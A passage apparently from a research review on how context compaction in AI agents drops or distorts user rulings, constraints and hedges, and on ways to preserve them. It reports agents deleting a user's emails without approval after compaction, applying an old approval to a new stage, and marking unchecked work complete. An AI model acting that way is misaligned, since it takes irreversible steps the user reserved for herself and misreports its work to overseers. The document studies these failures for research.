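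However, the averages combine different runs and models, which limits what can be inferred from them. Across all its compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. A mixture of models that lose many rules and models that lose few can produce the same pattern even if a rule's risk of being lost never falls. If half the runs used a model that lost 60% of the remaining rules at each compaction, and half used one that lost 3%, the average loss at the first compaction would be 31.5%, close to the real figure. After ten compactions, the first model would have almost no rules left and the second would still have 74%, giving an average of 37%, which is also close to the real figure.

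The mix of runs also changes as the number of compactions rises. With the lowest trigger tested, 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. Few Claude runs can have reached a tenth compaction, so part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 may come from Claude's lower figures dropping out of the average. Tracking individual rules from one summary to the next would show whether it does. For Maya, which model writes the summaries may matter more than how often the harness compacts.

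### Losing an instruction and acting against it

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting and then watched it quickly delete emails from her inbox. Wang and colleagues, citing her post and a Business Insider report, write that the deletions reportedly started after a large inbox triggered compaction.

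They then built a controlled version. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, received an inbox of 460 emails and a request to suggest which ones to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the transcript when it passed 100,000 tokens, using the same prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

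| Stage of the inbox experiment | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%), which is good evidence that the missing text mattered. The user had kept the choice to delete for herself, but when the agent deleted emails, it acted as though she had already decided to delete them.

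The researchers made only 20 summaries, 5 of which kept the instruction, and continued each one five times with slightly different wording, so the numbers are less precise than they look. They also didn't let any agent continue past 100,000 tokens with its full transcript. An agent that has read most of an inbox may be more willing to delete than one that has just started, so compaction may not account for the whole increase. Agents still made deletions after a reminder in 13 sessions, so having the instruction isn't always enough to prevent them.

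Another of their tests does include the full transcript. The same model responded to requests covered by six of the constraints, and it could write freely or call tools. It complied in 73% of cases with the full transcript and 32% after compaction. It behaved as required 28% of the time when it had never been given the constraint, so compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect. Placing the constraint after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%. Even with the full transcript, the model failed to comply in about a quarter of cases, and an agent could plausibly overlook a ruling in the same way.

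Results from real tasks are weaker. For the constraints from GitHub issues, the model chose the compliant option in 80% to 86% of cases after compaction, although the summaries kept at most 28.6% of the constraints. Each question had only two options, and a sensible programmer might choose the compliant one without having seen the constraint. The agent's earlier work may also have shown which option was compliant.

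*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* compared how often agents broke rules that the summary had dropped with how often they broke rules it had kept. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of the cases where the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly broke the ProgramBench rules before any compaction, so lost text can't explain those violations.

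An agent might be more likely to reopen a decision missing from its shortened context than to break a missing rule, though no experiment has measured this. An agent that has lost the ban on internet access may never need the internet, but one that has lost Maya's ruling and has to set up a database must either ask her or guess.

### What the agent can recover from elsewhere

Task scores can stay the same while summaries lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks of long tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run with the lowest trigger and about 2 with the highest, but its scores barely changed. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6, which like GPT-5.4 has a context window of about a million tokens, also barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on one benchmark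 with the lowest trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark, and scores on one of the three varied too much to support a conclusion.

The paper attributes this to the benchmarks having a fixed goal and agents saving their progress in files, so an agent can read its own code after compaction to see what it has done. Following the rules also counts for little in the scores. When the researchers scored every rule-breaking run as zero, runs with more compactions had lower scores, but those runs were also longer, and there were few violations.

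To measure how much the files help, Chen and colleagues gave the agent in their coding tasks only the original request and the partly edited code, without the history or a summary. It still completed 58% to 72% of the tasks, depending on how far the earlier agent had got. Adding a summary made no real difference a quarter of the way through, but it raised success by about 14 points at the halfway and three-quarter marks. In the search tasks, where the agent had no such files, it completed only 7% to 27% without a summary, and adding one raised success by 26 to 27 points.

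They conclude that when files preserve the work, the summary mainly needs to include things like "prior decisions, rejected alternatives, and unresolved next steps". Maya's ruling is this kind of information, because code written for B doesn't show that she settled on it.

Twelve recent models wrote the summaries in these experiments. Without compaction, the agents had solved every task in all three attempts. After compaction, they solved 56.7% on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. Losses were therefore substantial even for current models, although the test was demanding. It reduced even short histories to a tenth of their length and allowed the agent only as many further steps as the original run had taken.

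Some histories still compact very well. In one search task, the agent had to identify a literary critic from a few clues and then find the publisher of an article about him. It had used 145 rounds and about 700,000 characters without finding the answer when the researchers compacted the history. For eleven of the twelve summaries, most runs that continued from the summary succeeded. The successful runs needed a median of 14 more steps, while the original agent had needed 49 more. One summary included two search results that the agent had overlooked. The others mostly listed what it had tried, and agents continuing from them found those two results again.

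This example shows that compaction doesn't always do damage, but it provides little evidence about rulings. The right critic was Chinua Achebe, whom the original agent had searched for once, without result, and then dropped for the rest of the compacted history. Most of the summaries mentioned him only as one name among dozens. The later agents succeeded because they went back to him. They were right to do so, since the original agent had dropped him on weak evidence and better evidence was available online. In contrast, an agent that forgets Maya overruled it can't recover her ruling by searching the web.

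### A direct test

Measuring reopening properly would take pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether Maya made a decision. In one, she writes, "B, and that's final unless running costs exceed $5,000 a month." In the other, she writes a message of similar length that settles nothing, such as "Both have their merits, so I'll decide once I've seen the budget." The agent then spends several hours on the login page, so that neither the code nor later messages reveal her choice. The harness compacts both transcripts identically, and Maya's next request requires a database.

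In the version with the ruling, the agent reopens the decision if it asks which database to use, proposes A, or raises the migration cost as though nobody had considered it. Going ahead with B while saying it still disagrees doesn't count as reopening. In the version without the ruling, the agent makes a false settlement if it starts work on either database without asking, because Maya said she would decide.

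Either rate on its own would mislead. An agent that always asks never commits a false settlement but reopens every decision, and an agent that never asks does the reverse. Let *r* be the share of settled cases that the agent reopens, and *f* the share of open cases that it treats as settled. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent either asks or goes ahead. If the compacted text contains nothing about status, the agent will ask equally often in both versions, say with probability *q*. Then *r* = *q* and *f* = 1 − *q*, so the two rates add up to 1. The quantity

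1 − *r* − *f*

is therefore 0 when no information about status has reached the agent's behaviour, and 1 when the agent always acts correctly. An agent that reopens 20% of settled decisions and falsely settles 30% of open ones would score 0.5. The models that Zhan and colleagues tested on notes without sources acted about equally often with and without authorisation, which by this measure is a score of practically zero.

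The test would also need two comparison conditions. Running the same transcripts without compaction would show how often the agent reopens decisions anyway, a baseline that the 30.1% figure from *CompAct-Bench* lacks. Adding the full ruling after the summary would show how well the agent does when the information is prominent.

The inbox experiment suggests that researchers should make many separate summaries rather than continue a few of them many times. They would need about 200 independent transcripts in each condition to distinguish a reopening rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable reliability. The transcripts should come from several projects and contain different kinds of decision, since an agent may treat a decision about a database differently from one about a deadline or a file name.

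Another version should include a bill showing that running costs have reached $6,000 a month. That meets Maya's condition for reopening the database question, so the agent should raise it. Without this version, a summary could get a perfect score even if it recorded every ruling as final and left out the conditions.

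## When does compaction make an open matter look settled?

Compaction can make a tentative remark look like a decision. Suppose Tom writes, "Maybe we should just go with B?" and the harness compacts the transcript before Maya answers. The summariser, which has to list key decisions and next steps, writes, "Database: B. Next step: migrate the data." The agent takes this as an instruction and starts the migration.

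Compaction prompts may encourage a model to present an open matter as settled. For *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 published compaction prompts, of which 18 call for the decisions made and 17 for the remaining work. If the model has to fill in a heading for decisions and the transcript contains no firm decision, it may well put Tom's preference there.

The new wording then affects what the agent does. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a memory tool that turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". An agent then gave her access she wasn't entitled to. Agents granted access whether the note gave no source, named its source or cited a forged authority. They almost never did when the note described the value as "recorded but never verified". These were stored memories rather than compacted transcripts, but the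 result suggests that adding Tom's name to "Database: B" might not be enough to make the agent wait for Maya.

### Which hedges disappear

*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) argues that a compressor can't distinguish a qualifier that matters from padding when both are ordinary prose. The "maybe" in Tom's message looks like a word the summary can omit.

In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small model to summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos and counted hedges as a share of all words. Conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "might" and "I wonder", fell from about 5% of words to 0.9%. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" and "in some cases" became slightly more common. If the same is true of English chat, a summary is more likely to drop Tom's "maybe" than a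 formal sentence saying that B remains a possibility.

The summaries also used fewer words expressing certainty, so they didn't simply become more assertive. The same editing could reduce both "maybe B" and "definitely B" to "B", which would make the first look more settled than it was and the second less settled.

The drop probably overstates the loss of meaning, because people use many of these words as filler when they speak. The study also involved no agents, and the summariser, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, is far weaker than current models. A different method, which extracted medical sentences word for word, left the amount of hedging about the same, but it missed 77% of the relevant sentences in a sample of eight videos.

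### Conclusions that the summariser adds

A summary sometimes presents a decision as settled when nobody even proposed it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a model writing a memory can combine several true facts into a stronger claim, or record a plan as already carried out. For example, if Tom prefers B and Maya has asked for an estimate of the migration cost, the summary might say the team is migrating to B.

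An agent's own guesses can come to look settled in the same way. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads several files, blames one function for a failing test, and carries forward only the belief that it has found the root cause. If a later test contradicts that belief, the agent needs the observations behind it but no longer has them. Chen and colleagues found that agents were more likely to stop early when a summary presented tentative evidence as settled or dropped established progress. When a summary lost information, agents often repeated work until they ran out of steps.

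### Tracing failed runs back to the summary

Min and Chen looked for the summary entries that caused actual failures. They used OpenClaw's compaction method, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and summariser, on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps on behalf of simulated users. They ran each task three times, and 44 of the 270 runs failed. They excluded nine of the failures because the benchmark's reference solution was faulty.

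Language models annotated each of the other 35 runs. They started from the failed check, identified the action that caused the failure, and looked for an entry in the summary that this action carried out. They then judged whether anything the apps had returned before the compaction supported the entry. A second round of annotation agreed with the first in all 44 runs on whether the action followed an entry, and in 40 on whether the entry was supported.

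In 29 of the 35 runs, the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary. App output supported 4 of these entries and contradicted 3. The other 22 had no support.

Most often, in 15 runs, the summary changed the meaning of the user's request. One user wanted the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed a task to send her the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones she hadn't asked for. In 5 runs, the summary added a deliverable the user hadn't requested. For example, when a user wanted a refund, the summary added a task to report the resulting transaction, and the agent submitted a transaction number even though the user's task didn't call for an answer.

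In each of these cases, the user's words left a small matter open to interpretation. The summariser picked an interpretation, and the agent followed it as if the user had chosen it. The original request was still in the context, so the agent could have checked the summary against it. An agent can evidently still follow a summary over the user's own words when it has both.

The 29 of 35 figure is less striking given that one task template accounts for nine of the 35 failures. Counting each pattern once per template gives 15 of 19. There is also no comparable figure for successful runs, where an agent that has just lost its history presumably takes many of its good actions from the summary too. In a separate sample of 300 entries recording decisions or remaining tasks, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones. The tracing is therefore good evidence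 that agents act on things the summariser made up, but not that an unsupported entry is especially likely to be wrong.

### An approval applied to the wrong stage

An agent can also apply a real decision to the wrong question. In July 2026 a Codex user reported giving it a goal with several stages, each of which required the user's approval at the end. According to the user, Codex compacted its context, treated the approval of an earlier stage as approval of the current one, and continued without any new message from the user.

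This is one unverified report, and it doesn't include the compacted text, so Codex may have received an accurate summary and misread it. If the account is right, a real approval lost its scope, rather than a suggestion turning into a decision. This could happen if compaction shortened "approved stage two" to "the user approved".

Another user had complained about the same feature in April. That user said the compacted text left out the requirement to check the whole goal before declaring it complete, so the agent finished the tests it was running and marked everything done.

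### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen address this by checking each new summary before the agent sees it. Their software splits the summary into its bullet points and searches the removed part of the transcript for tool output relevant to each one. A separate model, Jev, receives the bullet points, this evidence, the previous summary and the user's request. It estimates the probability that each bullet point's content came from tool output or the previous summary, rather than consisting only of plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. The software deletes any bullet points that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

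This test classed 21.0% of the entries under decisions and 67.7% of those under remaining tasks in the AppWorld summaries as unsupported. These are upper bounds, because Jev often fails to recognise a source. The figure for pending user requests was 86.1%, but it is inflated because OpenClaw always puts the user's own request first in that section, and the request doesn't count as a source.

The check has to run at every compaction. Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions and tasks, but only 20.5% of these reappeared in the next summary, so the summariser was mostly writing new ones.

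In one test task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to no. But the summary recorded a decision to omit meditation. The agent deleted the line, and the task failed in two of three runs. With pruning, Jev gave the entry a score of 0.15 and the software removed it. The agent then went back to the user's request and succeeded in all three runs.

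The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs, on 168 tasks from AppWorld and on 95 from OfficeBench. OfficeBench covers office work with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
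| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

The gains amount to 15 and 12 tasks on AppWorld and 5 and 2 on OfficeBench, where the smaller gain is close to nothing. Average success per run rose in three of the four settings and fell by a point in the other. The judge costs less than a fifth of a cent per task, but not every model is suitable for the role. When the summarising model judged its own entries, the share of tasks solved in all three runs was higher than with ordinary summaries in one setting and lower in the other three.

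### How pruning could delete a true ruling

Maya's ruling would probably fail this test. She made it in a chat message, so no tool returned it, and the question put to Jev excludes entries that contain only decisions. The software could therefore delete an accurate record of her ruling, and later summaries would probably lack it too. However, a harness that keeps every user message would still have her words, and a ruling the agent had read in a project ticket would count as tool output.

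The benchmarks can't reveal this problem because each task has a single instruction, which stays in the context. Min and Chen acknowledge that in longer conversations, earlier user messages would also have to count as a source, and that they haven't tested this.

Even then, Tom's "Maybe we should just go with B?" would be a source for "Database: B". The judge would have to decide whether the message settled the question and whether Tom had the right to settle it, which is much harder than finding the message that mentions B.

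The judge also deletes many entries that do have a source. In the sample of 300, it kept only 64.2% of them. On one task, it removed a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the user's request, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs.

### Judging whether a suggestion stayed a suggestion

Another approach is to have a model check the summary against the conversation for changes of status. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a checklist that included whether a summary preserves "the certainty and status of what was said", so that suggestions, tentative plans and open issues don't appear as firm decisions, or the reverse. Claude models wrote and applied the checklist, and a summary had to satisfy every item to pass.

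The researchers first had a model revise the checklist using examples that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. The model then reviewed the checklist for gaps and ambiguities, without labels. Of 51 summaries that people had judged consistent, 78.4% passed before this review and 54.9% after it.

That fall measures how often the checklist rejects good summaries, not how often summaries turn suggestions into decisions, and the item on status was in the checklist both before and after the review. Two of the three items the review added would be useful for Maya's ruling. One covers superseded plans presented as final, and the other covers decisions reported without their conditions. But the review also removed allowances for loose phrasing that had been learned from the human labels, and the overall fall doesn't show which change caused it.

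When a summary must satisfy every item on a checklist, adding items makes good summaries more likely to fail. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of good summaries, independently of the others, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good summaries will pass. The benefit was that the checklist caught 85.7% of inconsistent summaries after two rounds of review, up from 81.6%.

None of these figures measures how accurately a model judges status, because people gave each summary a single label for overall consistency. Measuring that would require summaries that people had labelled specifically for status, including pairs that differ only in whether Tom suggested B or Maya chose it.

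### Trusting or doubting the summary

A harness can also tell the agent how much to rely on the summary. Codex CLI introduces the summary with a note telling the model to build on the work already done and avoid duplicating it (reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*). By contrast, Min and Chen quote a notice from Hermes, another agent product, that tells the model to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

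An agent that sees only "Database: B" and follows the Codex note will probably start work on B. That is right if Maya chose B, but wrong if Tom only suggested it. An agent that takes the Hermes notice seriously is more likely to ask, which protects Maya if B was only Tom's suggestion but annoys her if she had already chosen it.

Neither note shows whether a particular decision is settled or open, so switching notes reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose an agent with no information about status asks about half of all decisions, and an instruction to treat every summarised decision as final reduces that to 10%. The agent then reopens 10% of settled decisions instead of 50%, but wrongly treats 90% of open ones as settled instead of 50%. Its score on the direct test stays at 0.

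Which error to accept depends on what each would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a line such as "Database: B" reflects a real ruling, *Q* the cost of an unnecessary question, and *M* the cost of acting on a matter that is still open. Asking wastes *Q* with probability *p*, and going ahead costs *M* with probability 1 − *p*. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) *M* > *p* *Q*.

If nine in ten of the decisions recorded in a summary were actually made, asking to confirm one is worthwhile only when a mistake would do more than nine times as much harm as the disruption caused by the question. An unauthorised migration could easily do that much harm. An instruction to trust every summarised decision, or to doubt every one, will therefore be wrong for some of them.

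The compaction prompt in *FOCUS* (2026) instead warns the model writing the summary that its future self will trust the notes "as its own record", and tells it to include where each item came from and what is still unknown. If the model complies, the agent can tell Tom's suggestion from Maya's ruling, and both errors could become rarer at once. But the harness presents the notes to the agent as its own earlier message, which might make it less likely to question mistakes in them.

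## What makes a decision's status survive being summarised?

Even if a summary records Maya's ruling correctly, the next compaction can drop part of it, because the summariser has to shorten the earlier summary too. The form of the record may affect how much survives. "Database: B (Maya's decision, final)" has the same content as a note with "DECIDED BY: Maya" and "STATUS: final" on separate lines, but the words in brackets look easier to cut.

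Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, has tested this with factual claims rather than decisions. Kwon's experiments concern a claim's *standing*, meaning who made it, how sure they were and when it was true. Standing resembles decision status because a later reader can use either to judge how far to rely on the record.

### How claims lose their standing

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) classified the errors in misleading notes that language models had written for later use. In 11 of 20 misleading notes from conversations containing hearsay (55%), the model had dropped a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. The same was true of only 2 of 29 misleading notes from business emails (7%). In the other 27, the model had recorded something false, invented or merely inferred. For example, the model read an email asking Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report, and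 noted that Lynn works with Steve in logistics.

These percentages are shares of the misleading notes, although Kwon's later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer*, describes them as shares of all notes. Kwon deliberately built the hearsay into the conversations and was the only person labelling the notes. When Kwon relabelled 40 of the email notes, only 28 got the same label. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two settings is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident. Discussion of a pending decision is probably more like the hearsay, because much depends on who spoke and how firmly.

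Changing the model that writes the notes may not help. *Manufactured Confidence* tested four models in the same memory tool, and each turned hedged remarks into firm statements in at least four out of five cases.

The loss is also hard to catch afterwards. Kwon showed two Claude models the source and the note and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. Of 20 notes that Kwon considered misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10. The models often passed a note because it preserved the "core fact". By that reasoning, "Database: B" would be an adequate record of Maya's ruling, even though it omits that she made one. Kwon acknowledges that a differently worded question might do better.

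Kwon's own software searches for telltale words instead. On text that wasn't used to build it, it found 94% of explicit negations, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of the phrases that attribute a claim to somebody. English has many more ways to express uncertainty than to write "not". When Kwon added forty terms to catch unusual phrasings, the software found 92% of the examples that had prompted the additions, but only 14% of a new set.

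### Putting lost qualifiers back

If a check finds that a note has lost its standing, the harness can ask the model to restore that standing. *Explicit, Not Longer* reports a small trial with ten notes. The model repaired eight of them, which took 23.4% more input tokens, and another model call then compressed the notes. The repairs didn't change the final verdict on any of the eight. In four of them, the model had restored the standing as an aside, such as "(per informal report)", and the compression removed all four asides.

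The other four notes happened to put the decision's status on a labelled line, and it survived in three of them. It is unclear why those three didn't change a verdict, though the automatic check relied on matching words and may have missed them. The notes also differed in length and wording, so Kwon ran a larger experiment that varied only the form.

### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects such as office projects, medicine and news, and put each into two notes with identical content. One claim was that a patient is allergic to penicillin. In the first note, Kwon used separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY to record that the claim came from the patient's adult son and that nobody had confirmed it against records. In the second, Kwon put the same words in brackets after the claim.

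A Claude model then compressed the note together with seven unrelated ones, such as a notice that a meeting had moved to 9:45. It had to fit all eight notes into 25 words in total in one condition and 12 in the other, and it did each version three times. A model that saw only the compressed text and the bare claim then judged whether the text presented the claim as established fact, presented it as qualified, or left it out. The table shows how often the compressed text kept the claim with its qualification.

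| Claims and model | Labelled field | Bracketed aside |
|---|---|---|
| Original 60, Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Original 60, Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| 60 new claims, Haiku 4.5 | 28.6% | 13.1% |

The advantage is about 15 points in each row, and a few lucky claims can't explain it. With Haiku, the field did better on 37 of the original claims and worse on 2. With Sonnet, it did better on 30 and worse on 8. The rest were ties.

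An earlier version of the experiment, with only ten claims, had found an advantage of 3.7 points, which could easily have been chance. Kwon wrote the other fifty claims after seeing that result, and so might have picked ones that suited the hypothesis. Before testing them, Kwon published a prediction and a rule for deciding whether it had failed. The field then did better for 38 claims and worse for 1.

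With Haiku and the 25-word limit, the compressed text presented a claim as plain fact in 28% of cases when its standing was in brackets, but in 11% when it was in a field. It left out the claim altogether in 52% and 45% of cases, respectively. Storing Tom's suggestion as plain fact would make the agent more likely to treat it as settled, whereas losing it would do less harm because the agent would still have to ask.

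Those limits are very tight, and the advantage was small when the model could write more. Real compaction summaries are hundreds or thousands of tokens long, but they also cover far more material, so it is hard to know how much pressure there is to shorten or drop any one line.

### Labels, wording and length

Unlike an aside, a labelled field has labels and no brackets, takes up separate lines, and is slightly longer. To estimate what each of these differences contributed, Kwon wrote the original claims in four more forms and compared pairs of forms.

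| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the source and certainty | +9.7 points | +12.8 points |
| Taking them out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Then putting them in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped on both models, but extra length didn't. The irrelevant sentence may not have harmed results on Sonnet, though, because Kwon's word-matching software scored the same change as a 5.8-point gain. Full sentences made a clear difference only on Haiku. A developer choosing how to record decisions would therefore need to test the format on the model that writes the summaries.

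On both models, notes written in full sentences did about as well overall as notes with labels. So the sentences "Maya made this decision. It is final." might survive summarising about as well as two labelled fields. The advantage of fields is that ordinary software can check them. Kwon's checker rejects a record if the original names a speaker but the SOURCE field is empty, or if the original contains a hedge the checker recognises but CERTAINTY reads "asserted".

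Kwon compares the fields to the grammar of some languages, which requires speakers to indicate whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English speakers can leave this out, and so can a summariser. A required field makes the omission visible, but it doesn't prevent a wrong entry. A record that marked Tom's suggestion "STATUS: final" would be wrong even though every field was filled in.

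The evidence is narrow. One person designed the experiments and wrote all the claims, and both models in the main comparison are from Anthropic's Claude family. In the main runs, the model that compressed the notes also judged the results. When Haiku alone judged both models' earlier output, it agreed with the original verdicts 98% of the time, but it may make the same mistakes. Kwon also labelled 50 results by hand without knowing which form they came from, and agreed with the model on 43. The word-matching software confirmed that a decision's status survived more often in a field than in an aside on both models, but it can't recognise a label such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", so it couldn't confirm that labels were part of the reason.

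The paper lists nine claims that Kwon withdrew during the research, three of which had each been its main claim. Listing them is reassuringly candid, but the withdrawals also show how easily the conclusions changed with the data.

Summarisers may also treat rulings differently from claims. A summariser might read "final" as part of an instruction and keep it more readily than a remark about who reported an allergy. Or it might drop the whole entry for a decision because nobody is currently discussing it.

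### A ruling given over an objection

Fields helped least when a claim's sources disagreed, with an advantage of 12 points on Haiku and almost zero on Sonnet. These estimates are rough because there were only seven such claims, but the seven included three of the six claims on which fields did worst across the two models.

One of these claims was that the Helsinki office owns a client relationship. The sales team had named Helsinki, but the account plan named Berlin. There was only one SOURCE field, so both had to go into one line, "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin", and CERTAINTY read "contested". Kwon argues that this recreates the aside inside the field, because a summariser can again shorten the line, and doing so is likely to remove one side of the disagreement.

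Maya's ruling is similar, because the agent argued for A before she chose B. A record with one field for the whole discussion might contain "Maya chose B, agent objected over migration cost". If the summariser drops the second half, the agent can raise the objection again as though it were new. If it drops the first half, the record keeps the objection but loses her decision.

"Contested" was the right description of the Helsinki claim because neither source had the authority to settle it. Maya's decision was different because she had the authority to settle the disagreement, and it ended when she did. A record that listed only the two opinions would preserve the disagreement without showing that it was over.

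This suggests that the ruling and the objection should have separate fields, but that is an inference. Kwon calls allowing more than one attribution the obvious repair but hasn't tested it, even with claims. Separate fields could create another problem, because a later summary might keep one and drop the other. If only "OBJECTION: migration is expensive" survived, it would encourage the agent to reopen the decision. "OVERRULED BY MAYA: objection about migration cost" would be safer, because it still shows that the objection was overruled if the rest of the record is lost.

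Kwon's design would work well for testing this. Somebody could write sixty rulings, each made despite an objection, and record them with one field, with two neutral fields, or with a label that includes the outcome. After compression, a reader who hadn't seen the original would say whether each choice was settled and whether the person who settled it had already considered the objection. The results would show whether separating the two parts helps or just gives the summariser more to discard.

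### Asking the summariser to keep it

The simplest change is to tell the summarising model what to preserve. In their study of side constraints, Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's default compaction prompt with an instruction to keep every user constraint or requirement that should still apply later in the session, and to state each one explicitly with its conditions and details. They tested it on the chat transcripts, where summaries had kept almost no constraints.

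| Summarising model | Constraints kept, default prompt | Constraints kept, added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.3% | 37.6% |

Compliance also rose, from 54.6% to 65.5% with gpt-oss-120b's summaries and from 56.2% to 71.2% with Qwen3's. These are large gains for a two-sentence instruction, but the summaries still lost most of the constraints. These stitched-together chats are an especially hard case, so the instruction might work better on a single project. Wang and colleagues didn't try it on their other transcripts.

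Users can help a little by emphasising their instructions. In the tool-use transcripts, gpt-oss-120b with the default prompt kept 9% of constraints stated in their plainest form. It kept 22% when the user introduced them with "This is an important constraint:" and 24% when the user also said they applied for the rest of the session. Maya's "that's final" may therefore make her ruling more likely to survive, as well as showing the agent how firm it is. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, but users are unlikely to repeat a database decision that many times.

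An instruction about constraints may not cover decisions. "Use database B" describes what to build, so the summariser could reasonably file it as part of the task. A heading for decisions, like the one in Factory's sectioned summary, gives them a place but may not preserve their status. OpenClaw's prompt has a "Key Decisions" heading, where the model should list each decision with a "brief rationale". The model could include Maya's reasons there, but like the later Codex prompt, this one doesn't tell it to record who decided, whether the decision is final or which options were rejected. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists rejected options and negation among the inconspicuous details that later questions often depend on. A prompt for decisions would need to request these things explicitly, and no published experiment appears to have measured how much that helps.

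### Revising the prompt after failures

Developers can also use failed runs to find what the compression prompt is missing. In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on the same tasks with and without compression and picked out the tasks it completed only without compression. For each of these tasks, a model compared the full and compressed text and described what had been lost. Another model call used these descriptions to rewrite the compression prompt. The researchers generated several versions and kept the one that worked best on those tasks.

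A further round made the summaries shorter. This time the model looked at runs that had succeeded with compression, identified what the agent had actually used, and revised the instructions to leave out the rest. The two rounds together aim to maximise

E[*R*] − *λ* E[*C*],

where *R* is success on the task, *C* is the cost of the text the agent has to read, *λ* sets how much that cost counts, and E denotes the average over tasks. On three benchmarks, the method reduced the largest amount of text the agent held at once by 26% to 54%, and the agents completed more tasks than with existing compression methods. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) later applied both rounds to an OpenClaw-style prompt, so the method can start from the kind of prompt that products already use.

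Neither part of the formula measures whether the agent respects a ruling. If the agent loses Maya's ruling, guesses B and finishes the work, the run counts as a success and nothing is learned from it in the first round. The second round could make matters worse, because few runs would need the $5,000 limit and a model looking for unused text might well recommend dropping it.

The procedure would work with a different measure of success. A developer could run it on the paired transcripts of the direct test and count both reopening and false settlement as failures. The comparison with uncompressed runs would show which missing words caused the error. Kang and colleagues didn't test this, but it would need no change to the models.

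### Training a model to compact its own history

Training can change how a model writes summaries without anybody specifying what they should contain. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, so that it would act after compaction as it would have acted with the text that compaction replaced. (An unrelated method that selects parts of a stored history has the same name.) For every token the agent writes after a compaction, the training software compares two sets of probabilities for that token, one given the summary and one given the original text. It adds up the differences:

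*D* = Σ KL( *p*(token | summary) ‖ *p*(token | original text) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The model receives a higher reward for summaries with a smaller *D*. Training also pushes its later actions towards those it would have taken with the original text, and rewards it for completing the task.

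With this training, the model answered 62.8% of questions on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 58.2% after training on task success alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, it solved 51.1% instead of 46.8%. Better summaries don't explain the whole gain, because adding only the reward for summaries lowered the first score by 1.5 points and raised the second by 1.1. The full gain appeared only when the researchers also trained the later actions.

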